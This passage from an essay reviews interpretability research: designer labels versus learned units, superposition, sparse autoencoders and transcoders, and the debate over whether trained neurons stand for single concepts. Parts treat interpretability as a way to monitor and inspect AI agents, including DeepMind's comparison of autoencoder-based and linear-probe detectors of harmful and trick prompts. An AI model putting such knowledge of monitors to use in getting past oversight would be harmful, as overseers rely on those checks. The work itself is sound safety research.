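A designer's label is evidence even though the program doesn't use it. The labels in a fuse box don't affect the wiring either, but an electrician reads them first and then flips a switch to check. Labels can be wrong, however. Wentworth argued in the discussion of his post that large human-written programs are uninterpretable too, because variables drift away from what their names suggest, and that many ordinary bugs are examples of this. But he accepted that the problem is much worse in learned systems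 of the same size. That concession is important here because people wrote most of the rules and plans in traditional Soar and BDI agents.

Designers' labels are also often easy to check. Alex Khripin explained in *All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies* that "season" in a conventional program may come from a calendar, and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. A reader who lost both names could recover them by tracing where the values came from. Training a network doesn't keep such sources separate. The network may learn to override the valve sensor when other signals disagree with it, which protects against a broken sensor but makes it hard to say what the sprinkler unit depends on.

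Khripin and Wentworth disagreed about whether a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels is interpretable. Khripin said it is, because anyone can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth said it isn't, because anyone who takes it for a tree detector will be misled. They agreed about how the detector works, and the dispute would not have arisen if its designer had named it "many green pixels". It's safer to name a unit after what activates it than after what the designer hopes it will detect. If the delivery robot's child unit responds to anything short, upright and moving, a label with those words would let an observer see immediately why the robot stopped for a walking toy.

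Another reader of the post thought that the important word in "deep learning" was "learning". A neural network can be readable if a person chooses a meaning for each neuron and sets the weights to match, which is how the eight-unit robot was made. A probabilistic model learned from data can contain nodes that nobody has named. So a localist design does not guarantee labels. If an agent learned to use one unit for each concept, an observer would still have to find out which unit stood for which concept.

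Some systems combine human labels with learned weights. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that estimated the risk of death for patients with pneumonia and learned that those with asthma were at *lower* risk. This was true in the data, but only because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would have given asthma patients less of the care that had lowered their risk. The label "asthma" was accurate and the weight was easy to read, but neither showed that the weight reflected the treatment. The label would still help a doctor notice the problem, because she knows that asthma shouldn't protect anyone from pneumonia, whereas she would have no reason to question a negative weight on a feature labeled "G0560".

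### What remains without the labels

Even without labels, a smaller model may be easier to read than a larger one. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agreed with much of Wentworth's argument but thought that a probabilistic model could match a neural network with fewer nodes. A later comment under Wentworth's post compares a probabilistic model that has M unlabelled parameters with a neural network that needs N for the same task. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously more interpretable, but if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, people can't really interpret either. N is a thousand times M in both cases, so the difference depends on whether M is small enough for a person to get through. One commenter doubted that M would usually be much smaller than N. He expected it to be much smaller only where people already understand the process well, as in a physics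 experiment, or where the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn.

It also helps a reader to know what procedure the system follows. Suppose researchers took apart a trained network and found that it was doing Bayesian inference, the kind of updating in the sprinkler example, over a huge number of unlabelled nodes. As one commenter pointed out, this would be enormous progress, yet anyone who builds a probabilistic model already knows this about the model. In the renamed sprinkler model, someone who knows the rules of probability can still explain that G2290 fell from 0.87 to 0.4 because G1835 was enough to account for G3306. In a renamed ACT-R agent, she would still know that the agent recalled the matching memory with the highest activation. With a trained network, she knows what arithmetic is performed but not what it achieves.

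Wentworth partly accepted this argument. He added that the nodes of a probabilistic model are no easier to read than those of a neural network, because both are circuits in which each part depends directly on only some of the others. The probabilistic model's advantage comes from its inference procedure.

It also matters whether people designed the parts to do separate jobs. Engineers can test the radioactive-waste rover's vision network by itself because they have specified what its output should mean. End-to-end optimization instead adjusts every part of a system at once to improve the final result, so a part can take on any role that helps, including half of another part's. A commenter who raised this distinction thought it was real, but warned that systems might perform much worse without end-to-end optimization. He added that if the builder learns the probabilistic model from data, most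 of the remaining difference is one of degree.

Tan Zhi Xuan works on probabilistic programming, in which models are programs that make random choices. In the comments collected in *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*, Xuan distinguishes *structural* from *naming* interpretability. One of Xuan's examples is a method that learns programs to describe a series of measurements over time, building each program from pieces that people designed, such as a repeating cycle, a linear trend or a sudden change. Because the pieces have fixed meanings, a reader can tell from any learned program whether the series is periodic. The designer has limited what the learning process can produce, rather than labelling any particular result.

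Xuan hoped that names could be added later, and mentioned research that used language models to make obfuscated code readable again. Xuan was unsure how much capability this approach would sacrifice. It might lose a lot on low-level visual patterns, but less on tasks like learning how furniture parts fit together. If so, it would help least with perception, which is where a robot's trace already tends to end.

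### Game engines and models of the whole world

The pseudonymous writer gwern proposed a rule that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Xuan replied with three counterexamples: the Unity game engine, which can simulate physical objects; RenderMan, Pixar's software for simulating light; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand, but people wrote it and can keep improving it as they learn more.

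Byrnes agreed that gwern had exaggerated, but he was thinking of a learned model of the whole world. It would have to cover the usual colour of tyres, the American custom of not wearing white after Labor Day, and when to try a particular inequality on a maths problem. He thought such a model might be a billion times more complicated than Xuan's examples of learned programs, and he doubted its structure would stay readable. He also didn't see how anyone could automatically put English labels on the hunches of a great physicist. He concluded that probabilistic models were in "huge trouble" over interpretability, and that neural networks were worse.

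Writing everything by hand would not solve this. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, returns to the tyres, which come in many types, aren't all black, and don't look black when they are muddy. A program that listed all such facts would be so long that nobody could make sense of it. The alternative is to write an algorithm that learns the facts. That algorithm might be simple and clear, but Byrnes notes that the learning algorithm behind GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, was too, and it still produced weights that were very hard to understand.

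Good labels solve only one of several problems in understanding a model of that size. Nathan Helm-Burger, replying to Khripin, imagined a network with a billion nodes, each with an accurate description a few paragraphs long. He thought it would be more interpretable than an unlabelled network, but still overwhelming. Reading one description a minute without sleep, a person would need about 1,900 years to finish. He guessed that converting a neural network into this form would close 0.1% to 0.5% of the gap between present understanding and what people would need before trusting the system with critical decisions.

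*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous author 1a3orn, makes the related argument that networks are hard to interpret mostly because of the subjects they learn about, not because of their structure. If so, storing the same knowledge with one unit per concept would not remove most of the difficulty. *Research Agenda*, a proposal for building readable models of the world, offers a more hopeful comparison with the human mind, which can interpret its own very complicated model of the world in symbols. But an agent's observer has to read a model other than her own, and people are not very good at that.

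However, she may not need to read all of it. Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the amount of computation behind a single prediction. A decision tree, for example, reaches an answer through a series of questions. If each question has two possible answers and the tree branches evenly, a tree with a million endpoints needs only about twenty questions to reach any one of them. She could follow those twenty questions even though she couldn't hold the whole tree in mind.

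Participants in the discussion of Wentworth's post disagreed about the value of being able to trace a decision back through a tree. One regarded it as a victory over neural networks, while another objected that it would still be very hard to predict what a huge tree would do in a new situation. Tracing is most of what someone needs to find out why an agent made a particular decision, but a safety inspector who has to approve the agent in advance needs to predict its behavior too. Some readable formats also have longer paths than a tree does. In a large probabilistic model, one observation can shift the probabilities of thousands of nodes, and a single conclusion may depend on all of them.

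### Reading a trace with the names removed

If someone replaced every name in the rover's program with a random string, an inspector reading the trace would see that G12 turned on, that a rule then excluded G31, and that the rover chose G32 instead. The original names identify G12 as an obstacle, G31 as the route to waypoint B, and G32 as the route to waypoint C.

The inspector no longer knows what any part means. She can recover some of the meanings by experiment, such as putting a crate in the rover's way and seeing that G12 turns on. Researchers study neurons in much the same way. Wentworth's strongest point is that she needs this experiment even if the unit is called "obstacle", because she can learn only by testing whether it also responds to shadows. The name still saves her time by suggesting which experiment to try first.

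Renaming the parts does much less damage to her knowledge of the path. She can still see that G12 led the rover to reject G31, and can switch G12 off to confirm it. Lipton calls a model *decomposable* if every part has an intuitive explanation, and *simulatable* if a person can take it in as a whole or work through it in a reasonable time. Renaming destroys decomposability but leaves the number of steps unchanged. Lipton also warns that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, so the path through a localist design can be hard to follow even when its parts are clearly named.

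Even accurate labels can mislead someone who reads the parts of a model one at a time. In another of Lipton's examples, a model may link vaccination with either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader therefore can't interpret the weight on "vaccinated" without knowing what else the model includes, even though the label means the same in both versions.

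Whether a log is complete hardly depends on what the programmer called the rules, since a complete log is one that includes every rule that fired. At worst, an inspector may stop reading too early because a familiar name like "collision rule" sounds like a full explanation.

All of this assumes that the system has a trace to rename. For a trained network, people usually start with unlabelled neurons and add descriptions later. Lipton contrasts transparency, which concerns how a model works, with *post-hoc* explanation, which can be useful without showing how it works. People's accounts of their own decisions may also be post-hoc, since the process that explains a choice could be separate from the one that made it. A designer builds a mechanism to fit its label, whereas a label added to a learned unit is a hypothesis about a mechanism that nobody designed. Testing that hypothesis means changing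 the unit and seeing what happens.

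## The case for separating a distributed code into concepts after training

The neurons in a trained network come without labels, and they can be hard to label afterwards because some are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An observer who sees that this neuron is active still doesn't know which of these the model has detected.

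Some researchers conclude that people should label directions across many neurons instead of individual neurons. If a network stores each concept as such a direction, a second program might find those directions after training. The agent would keep the advantages of a distributed code, such as generalizing from children to adults, and its observer would get something close to one unit per concept.

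### Five features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used tiny networks to find out whether a network will store more features than it has units. Each network takes a list of feature values, x, squeezes it into a smaller set of units, h, and tries to restore the list as x′:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. The bias b is a fixed number added to each readout, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

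With five features and two units, the number of features the network kept depended on how often they were active. If they were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, with their directions at right angles, and dropped the other three. If each was active only 5 percent of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions spaced 72 degrees apart.

The network reads a feature by measuring how far the activity in the two units extends along that feature's direction. A fully active feature gives 1 along its own direction, cos 72° = 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions, and cos 144° = −0.81 along the other two. A bias of −0.31 cancels the false signal at the neighbours.

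| Feature | Feature 1 active: before bias | After bias and ReLU | Features 1 and 3 active: before bias | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the network recovers it at 0.69 and outputs zero for the others. Trained networks lengthen the directions a little, which makes up for this reduction. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network outputs zero for both and 0.31 for feature 2, because the two directions add up to a short arrow that points exactly along feature 2. If these were the delivery robot's features for *child*, *cat* and *car*, in that order, the robot would miss a child beside a car and weakly detect a cat instead.

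The network handles neighbouring features better. If 1 and 2 are active together, each adds 0.31 to the other, the bias subtracts it, and the network outputs about 1 for both. It therefore represents five of the ten possible pairs correctly, while for the other five it outputs a feature that is not active.

The scheme therefore needs features that rarely occur together. If each of the five is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the rest, two or more are active together in about 2 percent of inputs. If each is active half the time, this happens in 81 percent. Sparseness made overlapping patterns tolerable in Földiák's codes for the same reason.

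Neither of the two units can be labelled with a single feature, because each responds to several. If feature 1 lies along the first unit's axis, that unit's activation is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. The five directions can be labelled, since each stands for one feature. Larger networks have room for far more features, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another.

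Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Researchers now dispute whether neurons in language models are as mixed as the theory implies.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

The researchers knew the five features in the pentagon because they had made them up, but in a real network they have only the activity. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rebuild that activity from a learned list of directions, called a dictionary, using only a few directions at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design. From here on, x is the activity of one layer of a language model at one position in a text.

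The *encoder* computes an activation for each feature in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The dictionary usually has many more features than x has dimensions. A *sparsity rule* keeps most of the activations at zero, either by charging a penalty for activation or, in a version called TopK, by keeping only the *k* largest. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activity by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation:

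x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce a *loss* that combines the error in the rebuilt activity with the penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here c is a fixed offset, each direction dᵢ has length 1, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

The pentagon shows what the penalty does. Suppose the activity lies exactly along direction 1. The decoder can rebuild it perfectly with feature 1 at strength 1, or with features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each, since their sideways parts cancel out. Both explanations are equally accurate, but with λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 for feature 1 and 0.32 for the pair, so training favours feature 1. This is the right answer if the network's features really are sparse, which the method has to assume.

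A *transcoder* has the same parts as an autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the activity it takes in. Its features therefore describe steps in the layer's computation, while an autoencoder's features describe what is present at one point in the network. This makes transcoders more useful for the path test, and researchers connect their features into attribution graphs, which map how the network produced a particular output. Some transcoder features match single neurons.

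### Labels and interventions

An autoencoder's features come without descriptions. To describe one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common, or ask a language model to do so. They can then check the description by asking another language model to use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its activity and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the text on which the feature was active, and 98 percent of the text on which it was strongly active. No single neuron matched this feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English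 languages, with Arabic as a small part.

The researchers also set the feature to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the output changed to fit the label. These results are stronger evidence than the passages alone, because the autoencoder is trained without information about how the activity it rebuilds affects the model's output. Changing a feature to change the output is called *steering*.

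In 2024 Templeton and colleagues did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any position in the text. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in photographs, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model kept writing about the bridge. Other features responded to deception and to security flaws in code. The researchers warned against reading too much into these, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone.

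### Can people read directions more easily than neurons?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, compared the two directly in three online experiments. They used ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. They recruited 560 people and, after excluding those who failed the practice or attention checks, analysed 15,720 answers from the remaining 393.

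Their "local" units were 80 neurons from 43 of the network's layers. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used CRAFT, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to break the network's activity on those photographs into ten directions. They compared the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest. Each participant saw either neurons or directions, and completed 40 trials.

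In each trial, a panel on the right showed nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction, and a panel on the left showed nine that barely activated it. Participants chose which of two images between the panels shared the same visual elements as the images on the right. Someone guessing would be correct half the time. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, the nine images on the right have less in common, so the choice should be harder.

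Participants could sometimes succeed without identifying the feature. If the left panel was full of monkeys and one of the two middle images showed a monkey, they could pick the other. Experiment II therefore tried to fill both panels with the same kinds of objects. Experiment III added computer-generated images designed to activate the neuron or direction.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Correct for directions | Correct for neurons | Odds of a correct answer, directions relative to neurons |
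|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: photographs | 138 | 83.5% | 78.8% | 1.6 |
| II: similar objects in both panels | 133 | 85.1% | 76.2% | 2.5 |
| III: photographs and generated images | 122 | 80.0% | 74.1% | 1.5 |

The odds in the last column come from the researchers' statistical models, which allow for differences between participants and between units. Directions did better in all three experiments, though the result was only just statistically significant in the first (p = 0.04). The gap was widest in Experiment II, but the difference between the gaps in the first two experiments could have been chance (p = 0.13).

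The advantage of directions over neurons also grew with depth in all three experiments. In the fitted models, participants did better on directions from later layers, while their scores on neurons hardly changed. This helps anyone trying to read an agent's reasoning, because later layers are closer to the decision.

Colin and colleagues then tested how much the network relied on each neuron or direction. They set the neuron's or direction's activation to zero on the 300 images that activated it most and measured how far the network's score for its answer fell. Removing directions lowered the score more than removing neurons in every block of layers except the earliest. Some of this difference is expected, since a direction can draw on many neurons and removing it may take away more of the layer's activity.

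The experiments show a moderate advantage for separated concepts over individual neurons. Participants were still right about neurons at least 74 percent of the time, so most of these neurons had a pattern people could recognize. Colin and colleagues call their measure a loose proxy for interpretability, because someone can group pictures correctly without being able to explain what they share. The task covered only part of the meaning test, and participants did not have to explain a decision.

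The experiments also didn't compare a distributed system with a localist one. Every "local" unit was a neuron in a trained network that wasn't designed or trained to use one neuron per concept. None was like the robot's *child* unit, which its builder designed to stand for children. And a direction is readable because it stands for one thing, which is what localists want from a unit. The result supports looking for concepts in directions when a network is already distributed, but it doesn't show that a builder should choose a distributed network in the first place.

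### What the dictionary leaves out

A dictionary never rebuilds the network's activity perfectly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activity. Making the dictionary larger also left many features unused. In the dictionary with 34 million features, 65 percent were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million pieces of text, which left about 12 million active features.

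Bricken and colleagues measured the leftover part by its effect on the model's predictions. Replacing the layer's activity with the autoencoder's version worsened the predictions 21 percent as much as removing the layer's contribution altogether. With 131,072 features instead of 4,096, the figure fell to 5.5 percent. They expected to need more and more features to explain each further bit of the activity. For the completeness test, the size of the leftover part matters less than whether it contained a cause of the action, which can't be determined from the average.

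The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In the small model, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues compare this *feature splitting* to changing the magnification, and the three features did pick up real differences in what the model would predict next. But an observer can't count the concepts that went into a decision without first choosing a dictionary size. Plaut and McClelland's builder had the same difficulty deciding which kinds of toast should get a unit.

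*Absorption* is more misleading. It happens when a general feature stays off in some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. Something similar happened with the Arabic feature, which did not respond to several instances of the prefix "al-" that a different feature responded to. If a robot's *child* feature were off whenever a *child in a raincoat* feature was on, an observer who checked only *child* would wrongly conclude that the robot had missed the child, even though the label was right whenever the feature was active.

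A second training run can also produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), who cite this finding in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, add that this kind of problem often has no unique solution. Some features do recur. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start, its dictionary contained an Arabic feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the original's. But two observers with different dictionaries could still explain the same decision differently, and both explanations might pass the usual checks.

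### Good scores from random networks

Those checks are easier to pass than researchers had assumed. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The copies should contain no learned concepts.

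The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model describe each one, and tested how well the description identified the text that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to about chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so the test didn't give everything a high score. In the smallest models, the random versions also scored worse than the trained ones.

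Random networks probably score well because text is already sparse and meaningful before a network processes it. A rare word produces a distinctive pattern even in a random network, and an autoencoder can find that pattern. Heap and colleagues saw signs of this in features from random networks, which tended to respond to one word or a few, however deep the layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. Bricken and colleagues had earlier scrambled their small model's weights and found that many of the resulting features responded to single words. They could make little sense of the rest. Trained networks therefore contain something that random networks lack, but an average score for how well descriptions fit the features doesn't detect it.

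Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from features they knew. Their data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, like a much larger version of the pentagon. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, but the TopK design recovered only 43 percent of the true features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. This is worrying for anyone who studies accidents, because the feature that matters might be one that is rarely active in the robot.

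The sparsity rule made an even bigger difference when all the features were equally common. TopK then recovered 99.9 percent of them, while a close variant called BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200.

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fit, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. A steering test required changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The restricted versions scored 0.73 on this test, and the ordinary ones scored 0.72.

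But "close to random" allowed each direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees, so training could still change the directions substantially. When the researchers froze them completely, the steering score dropped to around 0.6, and the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design. Learning the directions therefore helps, but the results still weaken the argument from steering, because an observer can change a model's behavior using directions that are partly arbitrary. A successful intervention shows that a direction affects the output, but not that the network uses it as a unit. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

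### A practical test at Google DeepMind

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a test of autoencoders that didn't depend on interpretability scores. They reasoned that if autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, autoencoders should help with some useful task. Their task was to detect whether a user was asking Gemma 2, a chat model, to do something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of different kinds, including attempts to trick the model that were not in the training data.

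The alternative was a *linear probe*, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each part of the model's activity but doesn't show which concepts it relies on. The team expected a detector built from a few autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts. It scored above 0.999, where 1 means that it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples well. With about 20 features, it fitted them but did worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half the gap.

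One comparison shows that the leftover activity mattered. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, the score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the autoencoder trained on chats. The score on the training prompts fell by only about 0.001. So the autoencoder had discarded information that helped to identify harmful requests, and testing on the training prompts alone would barely have shown the loss.

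The features did help the team notice that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have learned to look for question marks. The team fixed the data before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* examined more datasets and reached a similar conclusion. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find the flaws in the data.

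Smith and colleagues made autoencoder research a lower priority. They still considered autoencoders useful for exploring unexplained behavior. But they no longer expected autoencoders to reveal a model's true list of concepts, and they doubted that such a list exists.

### What the defenders answered

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied that detecting harmful prompts was the wrong test. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat a linear probe, because the experiment tests whether detectors generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, and they might not. The DeepMind researchers answered that they had based their decision on several failures, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoder had missed the right concepts.

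Marks preferred tests in which a person reads the features and acts on what they mean. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had a program that guessed people's professions from their biographies, partly by relying on gender. They removed that influence by finding the gender features and switching them off, without needing any examples labelled by gender. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task had been easier than he thought. That made him less confident that the method would work on more complicated tasks, but he still thought interpretability could solve this kind of problem when almost no other technique could.

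Another participant in the exchange with Marks pointed out that a benchmark defines "harmful intent" in its author's terms, while the model may use a slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent. A linear probe learns the author's concept from the labelled examples, so its accuracy doesn't show what caused the model's decision. To predict what the model will do, an observer needs the model's own concept, even if it is worse at sorting the benchmark's prompts. The commenter suggested that a fairer test would be to predict from the features whether the model will refuse a request.

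This defence gives up some of the original ambition. Marks was happy to treat autoencoders as a fancy way of clustering activity, loosely connected to the model's mechanisms, and thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already. An investigator could use such a tool to decide what to test next, but she couldn't treat its list of active features as a complete record of the causes, as she could with a complete Soar trace.

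### Lists of concepts and how they fit together

Even a perfect list of features might not show which concept plays which role in a sentence. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that if a sentence's representation is only the sum of its concepts, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same representation. This is the binding problem again, and it applies to the sums that a standard autoencoder produces. Adding a separate feature for each pairing of concept and role, such as *cats as subject*, would again require too many features.

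Their alternative is a *tensor product representation*, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. It multiplies a vector for each word by a vector for its role and then adds up the results. Suppose that *cats* is (1, 2), *dogs* is (3, 1), *subject* is (1, 0) and *object* is (0, 1), leaving out the verb. A plain sum gives (4, 3) for both sentences. Multiplying by the roles puts the subject in one pair of units and the object in another:

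| Sentence | Subject units | Object units |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

With these simple role vectors, this is the scheme Hinton and colleagues proposed in 1986. If the roles are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both words spread over all four units, so no unit represents only the subject or only the object. Anyone who knows the role vectors can still separate the words with simple arithmetic.

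McCoy and colleagues looked for this structure in seven language models. They trained an explicit formula of this kind to reproduce each model's internal representations. When they replaced the representations with the formula's output, the models' behavior hardly changed. They could also edit the structure. When they moved *clever* to the other role in a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula even worked for words in roles they had not filled in its training data, which suggests that the models combine words and roles systematically instead of storing each combination separately.

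This is more useful to an observer than a list of active concepts, because it could distinguish a robot that is avoiding a child from one that expects the child to avoid it. But the researchers have to propose the roles before they can look for them. They tested the method most thoroughly on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, where people have long studied what the roles might be. Nobody has worked out a comparable set of roles for the considerations an agent weighs when it chooses an action.

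## Whether trained neurons already stand for single concepts

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they believed that a network's own neurons each mixed too many concepts to be readable. In 2026 several groups argued that this belief was largely wrong. If most trained neurons already stand for one concept each, an observer could read them directly, without a second network that leaves some activity unexplained and has an unstable dictionary. But it is hard to show that a neuron stands for only one thing, as neuroscientists had already found.

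### One picture in a hundred

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and their colleagues reported recordings from single brain cells in epilepsy patients looking at photographs. One cell fired for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for almost nothing else the patient saw. Another fired for pictures of Halle Berry and also for her written name. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thought recordings like these supported localist coding. Quian Quiroga's team thought the recordings showed a sparse code, in which the same cell would respond to other people or objects too.

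Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) explain in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* why the recordings can't show whether the Aniston cell stands for a single concept. The patient saw only about 100 pictures, and they cite an estimate that 50 to 150 other pictures would also have activated the cell.

Suppose the patient could recognize 10,000 people and things, and the cell responded to 100 of them, or 1 percent. After finding that it responds to Aniston, the researchers test 99 others at random. The chance that it responds to none of them is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37 percent, so a cell that responds to 100 concepts would often appear to respond to only one. Even if the cell responds to none of the 99, the researchers can be 95 percent confident only that it responds to fewer than about 3 percent of what the patient can recognize, which could still be almost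 300 things.

With a small artificial network, nobody has to guess. Gale and colleagues trained networks to sort 500 patterns into ten classes and then showed each network every pattern. They counted a neuron as selective for a class if its activations for the members of that class didn't overlap with its activations for anything else. For a neuron that turns on for its class, they measured *selectivity* as

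selectivity = lowest activation for any member − highest activation for any non-member

If the delivery robot had a learned neuron whose activation was at least 0.7 for every child and at most 0.4 for everything else, its selectivity would be 0.3. A single statue that raised the activation to 0.8 would lower the selectivity to −0.1, and the neuron would fail. Usually 0 to 10 percent of the hidden neurons passed. Chance can't explain these passes, since the probability that a random ordering would separate one class of 50 patterns from the other 450 is about 4 in 10⁷⁰.

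Nobody can show a language model every possible text, so researchers who study larger networks use less strict measures. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) measures how selective the neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, are for diagnoses in hospital emergency records. For each neuron and diagnosis, Knauer and Rodner found the fraction of neurons linked to the diagnosis at least as strongly as that neuron, and took −log of that fraction as a score. A neuron's selectivity for a diagnosis is that diagnosis's share of the neuron's total score. Most neurons were not selective, and none had a selectivity above 0.73, where 1 would mean a link to only one diagnosis.

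This measure depends on how many concepts the researchers test. Suppose a neuron scores 6 for one diagnosis and 1 for each of the others. A score of 6 means that only about one neuron in 400 is linked to that diagnosis as strongly, and 1 is the average when a neuron and a diagnosis are unrelated. The neuron's selectivity is 6/8, or 0.75, if the list has three diagnoses, but 6/26, or 0.23, if it has 21.

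### What the strongest activations leave out

Researchers usually begin studying a neuron in a language model by reading the passages that activate it most. This can mislead them even if they search billions of words. If the robot's learned neuron reached 0.9 or more for children and about 0.5 for dogs, postboxes and folding signs, its twenty strongest examples would all be children, so a researcher would label it "child".

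Whether that label explains the robot's behavior depends on how the next stage uses the neuron's activation. If the robot stops only when the activation exceeds 0.8, the neuron's response to postboxes doesn't matter. If the threshold is 0.4, the robot also stops for postboxes, and someone who relied on the label would not know why.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. They tested how easily an evaluator could tell texts that activate a neuron from texts that activate something else. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only each neuron's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it sampled from the whole range. The weaker activations tended to fall into several groups, each of which made sense by itself.

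Showing that a neuron has a single meaning requires evidence that its strong activations have something in common and that its weak ones have little effect on what the network does.

### Two famous examples reconsidered

Much of the belief that neurons mix unrelated concepts came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described one of its circuits as evidence that networks mix concepts this way. Cammarata withdrew that interpretation in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that neurons are a network's readable building blocks and that researchers had misread the best-known evidence against this view.

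In the 2020 circuit, a car detector appeared to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had thought this was superposition, in which the network stored "car" as a pattern over dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. But Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that pattern. He says he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other that has been published.

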